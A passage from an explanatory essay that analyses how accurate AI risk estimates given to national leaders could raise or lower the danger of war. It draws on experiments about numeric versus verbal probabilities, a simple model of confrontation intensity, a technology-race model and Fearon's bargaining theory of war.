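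The numbers may also have made the mission sound more dangerous than the words did. Some participants read that harm to civilians was "unlikely", while others read that it had a 35 per cent chance. Friedman and colleagues cite research in which people typically took "unlikely" to mean about 16 per cent. Participants also read that the hostages were "likely" (or 65 per cent likely) to be in the building and that, if they were there, it was "very likely" (or 80 per cent likely) that soldiers could bring them out alive. Multiplying these percentages gives a 52 per cent chance of success, but someone who read only the words could easily have imagined better odds. The researchers leave open whether numbers made people think harder about the risks or just made them reluctant to base a decision on a number.

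Another of their results is more relevant to AI delegates. When they varied the odds, participants generally opposed proposals with poor odds and supported those with favourable ones. This is good evidence that officials respond to estimates of risk, at least in fictional scenarios. But because favourable odds increased their support, a delegate that reported such odds would have made them bolder.

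In a second experiment, officials estimated probabilities themselves. Those who used percentages scored 14 per cent worse on average than those who used words, because they gave more extreme answers. Most of the gap came from the weakest forecasters. A prime minister who asks her staff for percentages to compare with her AI delegate's may therefore get worse estimates from them than if they had used words.

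### When accurate information raises the risk

Even a perfectly accurate delegate can make a leader more dangerous on average. In the model of one leader's choice, she picks an intensity of confrontation, x, and runs a risk of qx. Here q = 1 represents the 2 per cent danger per unit of intensity that she faced with her human staff, so a risk of 1 means a 2 per cent chance of disaster. Her loss in a disaster, D, is also scaled to 1.

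Suppose q is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. Without a delegate, the leader can only act on the average, 1. With a perfect delegate, she learns which value is true before she chooses x.

If her gains level off, with B = 2x − x²/2, she chooses x = 2 − q. If B = 2√x, she chooses x = 1/q². The table also includes B = ln x, where she chooses x = 1/q.

| Gains from confrontation | Average risk without information | She learns q = 0.5 | She learns q = 1.5 | Average risk with information |
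|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 1 | x = 1.5, risk 0.75 | x = 0.5, risk 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | x = 2, risk 1 | x = 0.67, risk 1 | 1 |
| Square-root | 1 | x = 4, risk 2 | x = 0.44, risk 0.67 | 1.33 |

In every row, the leader confronts more after good news and less after bad news. When her gains level off, good news adds half a unit of confrontation and bad news removes half a unit. The average risk falls because she adds confrontation when it is safe and removes it when it is dangerous. With square-root gains, good news adds three units, while bad news removes only about half a unit. Each added unit is fairly safe, but she adds so many that the average risk rises by a third.

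On average, the information never leaves the leader worse off. With square-root gains, her expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. People who would suffer in the war but gain nothing from the confrontation are worse off, because they face a third more risk.

This example assumes that she was right on average before she had the delegate. Accurate information would be more likely to restrain an overconfident leader. If she had always acted as if q were 0.5, her average risk with square-root gains would have been 4, and learning the truth would cut it to 1.33. If she had been too frightened and had always acted as if q were 1.5, her average risk would have been 0.44, and learning the truth would triple it. The case for accurate information is therefore strongest for overconfident leaders, who worry people most, but the same information would also remove some unjustified fear that was keeping other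 leaders out of trouble.

The frigate example gives the same result without curves. Suppose the staff's 5 per cent estimate averages two equally likely cases, in which the chance of war is 1 per cent or 9 per cent. The prime minister, who accepts at most a 2 per cent risk, keeps the frigates in port if she knows only the average. If a delegate tells her which case is real, she sends them half the time, and her average risk rises from almost nothing to 0.5 per cent. A bolder leader with a limit of 6 per cent would send them knowing only the average. If the delegate tells him which case is real, he keeps them in port when the risk is 9 per cent, and his average risk falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

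### What rivals do with better information

Information can also change how two governments compete. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state starts with some level of research capability and decides how much of it to spend on safety, which slows its progress. The winner uses the technology, and if it has neglected safety, it may cause a disaster that harms both states equally.

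States that learn how strong their rival is compete less if the gap in capability is wide, because the one behind has little hope of catching up, but they cut safety to get ahead if they are nearly level. If the slightest lead decides the race, the leading state's level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the gap in capability divided by "enmity", a measure of how much a state minds the other winning. When enmity is 0.9, a gap of 0.9 lets the leading state be completely safe, but a gap of 0.09 reduces its safety to 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster.

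States gain less by cutting corners on safety when luck plays a larger part in who wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if each state already knows its own strength, revealing its rival's strength makes the race more dangerous only when small leads are very likely to decide it. They also find that the race is always at least as dangerous when each state knows its own strength as when neither does. A state that does not know whether it is ahead or behind cannot tell whether neglecting safety would help it.

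The paper's example of two close rivals is the space race. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States revived a delayed programme and launched its own satellite within four months. The paper uses the missile race to show that secrecy can be dangerous too. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and Americans who believed they were behind built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it.

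The information in this model is about each state's capability. Both states already know exactly how dangerous it is to cut safety, so the model can't show what would happen if an AI told them the risk. The model is still relevant to a crisis, because a delegate that estimates the danger would probably estimate the neighbour's strength too. The prime minister might take more risks to gain an advantage if the delegate found the two navies evenly matched, or give way if it found hers much weaker.

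Accurate knowledge can cause a war if only one side has it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, there should usually be a peaceful bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. Two rational governments with the same information should also agree on their chances of winning. But governments may fail to find a bargain if each knows something the other does not and has a reason to hide it or lie about it.

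In the earlier example of disputed waters worth 100 units, suppose a war would cost each side 5. If both governments think their chances are equal, each will accept any split that gives it at least 45, so they can easily agree. Now the prime minister's delegate correctly works out from secret intelligence that she has a 70 per cent chance of winning. She holds out for at least 65 while the neighbour still wants at least 45, so no split can satisfy both. If she could prove what she knew, the neighbour would settle for 25 and they could agree again.

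A leader whose AI delegate puts her chance of winning a war at 70 per cent may be unable to prove it to her opponent. Showing him the evidence could reveal her source or her war plan, which he could use to lower her chances. If she only announces the figure, he has no reason to believe it, because she would gain by claiming 70 per cent whatever her delegate had found. In Fearon's model, announcements that cost nothing change neither the other side's demands nor the risk of war. A government can make itself more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but that may make war more likely.

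Fearon's historical example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, so they made no real compromises over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had much better intelligence, and its chief of staff put the chances of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. The Japanese could not explain why their chances were so good without endangering their plan of attack. They attacked even though their accurate estimate gave them an even chance of losing.

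AI could reduce this problem by helping each government work out what the other is hiding. It could also make the problem worse if only one government has a good system, or if each system relies on secrets that the other lacks. Governments can misrepresent their estimates of danger just as they can misrepresent their estimates of strength. A prime minister who uses her frigates as a threat wants the neighbour to think the frigates might start a war, so if her delegate privately estimates the chance at 1 per cent, she has a reason to announce 9 per cent. Two governments could avoid this by giving their data to one system that neither controls, but each would have to hand over the secrets it most wants to keep from the other.
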